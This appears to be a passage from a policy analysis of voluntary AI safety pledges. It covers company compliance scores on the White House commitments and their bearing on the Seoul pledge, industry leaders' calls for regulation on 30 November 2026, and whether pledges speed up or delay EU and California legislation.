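Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be right, because only five companies scored at all and none met more than two of the three indicators. Even if all five had met two, the average would have been 21%. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

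A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights, and some of the signatories barely develop models of their own. Scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without models that generate audio or images got the points automatically.

### How far the results apply to joint statements

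Some of these results apply almost directly to the Seoul pledge. Nine of its 16 original signatories had also made the White House commitments, and the companies affirm nearly the same eight items in one paragraph of the pledge. Those nine averaged about 64% on Wang and colleagues' figures, which is a fair estimate of how well they were keeping the commitments in that paragraph when the study ended.

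The rest of the pledge, including the commitments to set thresholds and to stop, has no equivalent in the White House list. The study also ended six weeks before the Seoul deadline. Most of the companies were dealing with their own government, which buys their products, can investigate them and might regulate them. Compliance with joint statements may be lower because a company has less to fear from disappointing a group of foreign governments, but it could be higher where those governments control a large market, as the EU does.

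None of these studies compares companies that signed with similar ones that did not. Like studies of national policy, they can't easily show that a commitment changed anything, because a company can promise what it already intends to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they changed because of it, but no joint statement has yet required this.

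### The appeals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of three of the largest AI developers called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what each leader wanted.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government stop them from training or releasing a model. In his view, only a law could make every company comply. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact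 on human control. His is the only one of the three appeals that directly supports a joint statement.

Amodei and Altman had called for restraint in September, and several companies then signed the voluntary White House accord. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was no new law. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. He has a point about fixed costs, since an audit that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a company with ten employees. Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by covering only the largest developers, as California did, but small models that anyone can download and alter also carry risks.

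The appeals are better evidence of what the leaders think than of what their companies will accept. The Future of Life Institute found in July that public messages from the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation. Amodei offered something more concrete when he wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The company did so nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that the pledge did not determine whether it would slow down.

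### Do voluntary pledges prepare for law or delay it?

The strongest case that pledges prepare the way for law comes from Europe and California. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, a few companies adopted them, and the Seoul pledge spread them to more companies. Legislators then had something definite to require. Under the EU's code of practice, companies must give their frameworks to the AI Office. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Part of what Meta and Amazon promised voluntarily in Seoul is now a legal duty. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in May 2024 but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

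The opposing view is that a pledge lets ministers appear to act while they delay legislation. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 whether it would make commitments compulsory, a spokesperson said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Britain still has no frontier AI law, but it is difficult to prove that the pledge caused the delay, because a government reluctant to regulate can always find a reason to wait. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of action when a company has changed nothing.

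The two views fit different governments. The EU was already writing its law when companies made their promises, and it used those promises to fill in the law's details. The Trump administration did not want a law, and the White House accord gave it an alternative to cite. A pledge probably speeds up regulation where legislators have already decided to act and makes it easier to delay where they have not.

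Turning pledges into law also gives companies a reason to write weaker frameworks, if a state can fine them for breaking their own. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy, perhaps to keep its ambitions apart from its legal duties. The EU's code deals with this incentive better than California's law because it specifies some of what a framework must contain. For example, a company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.
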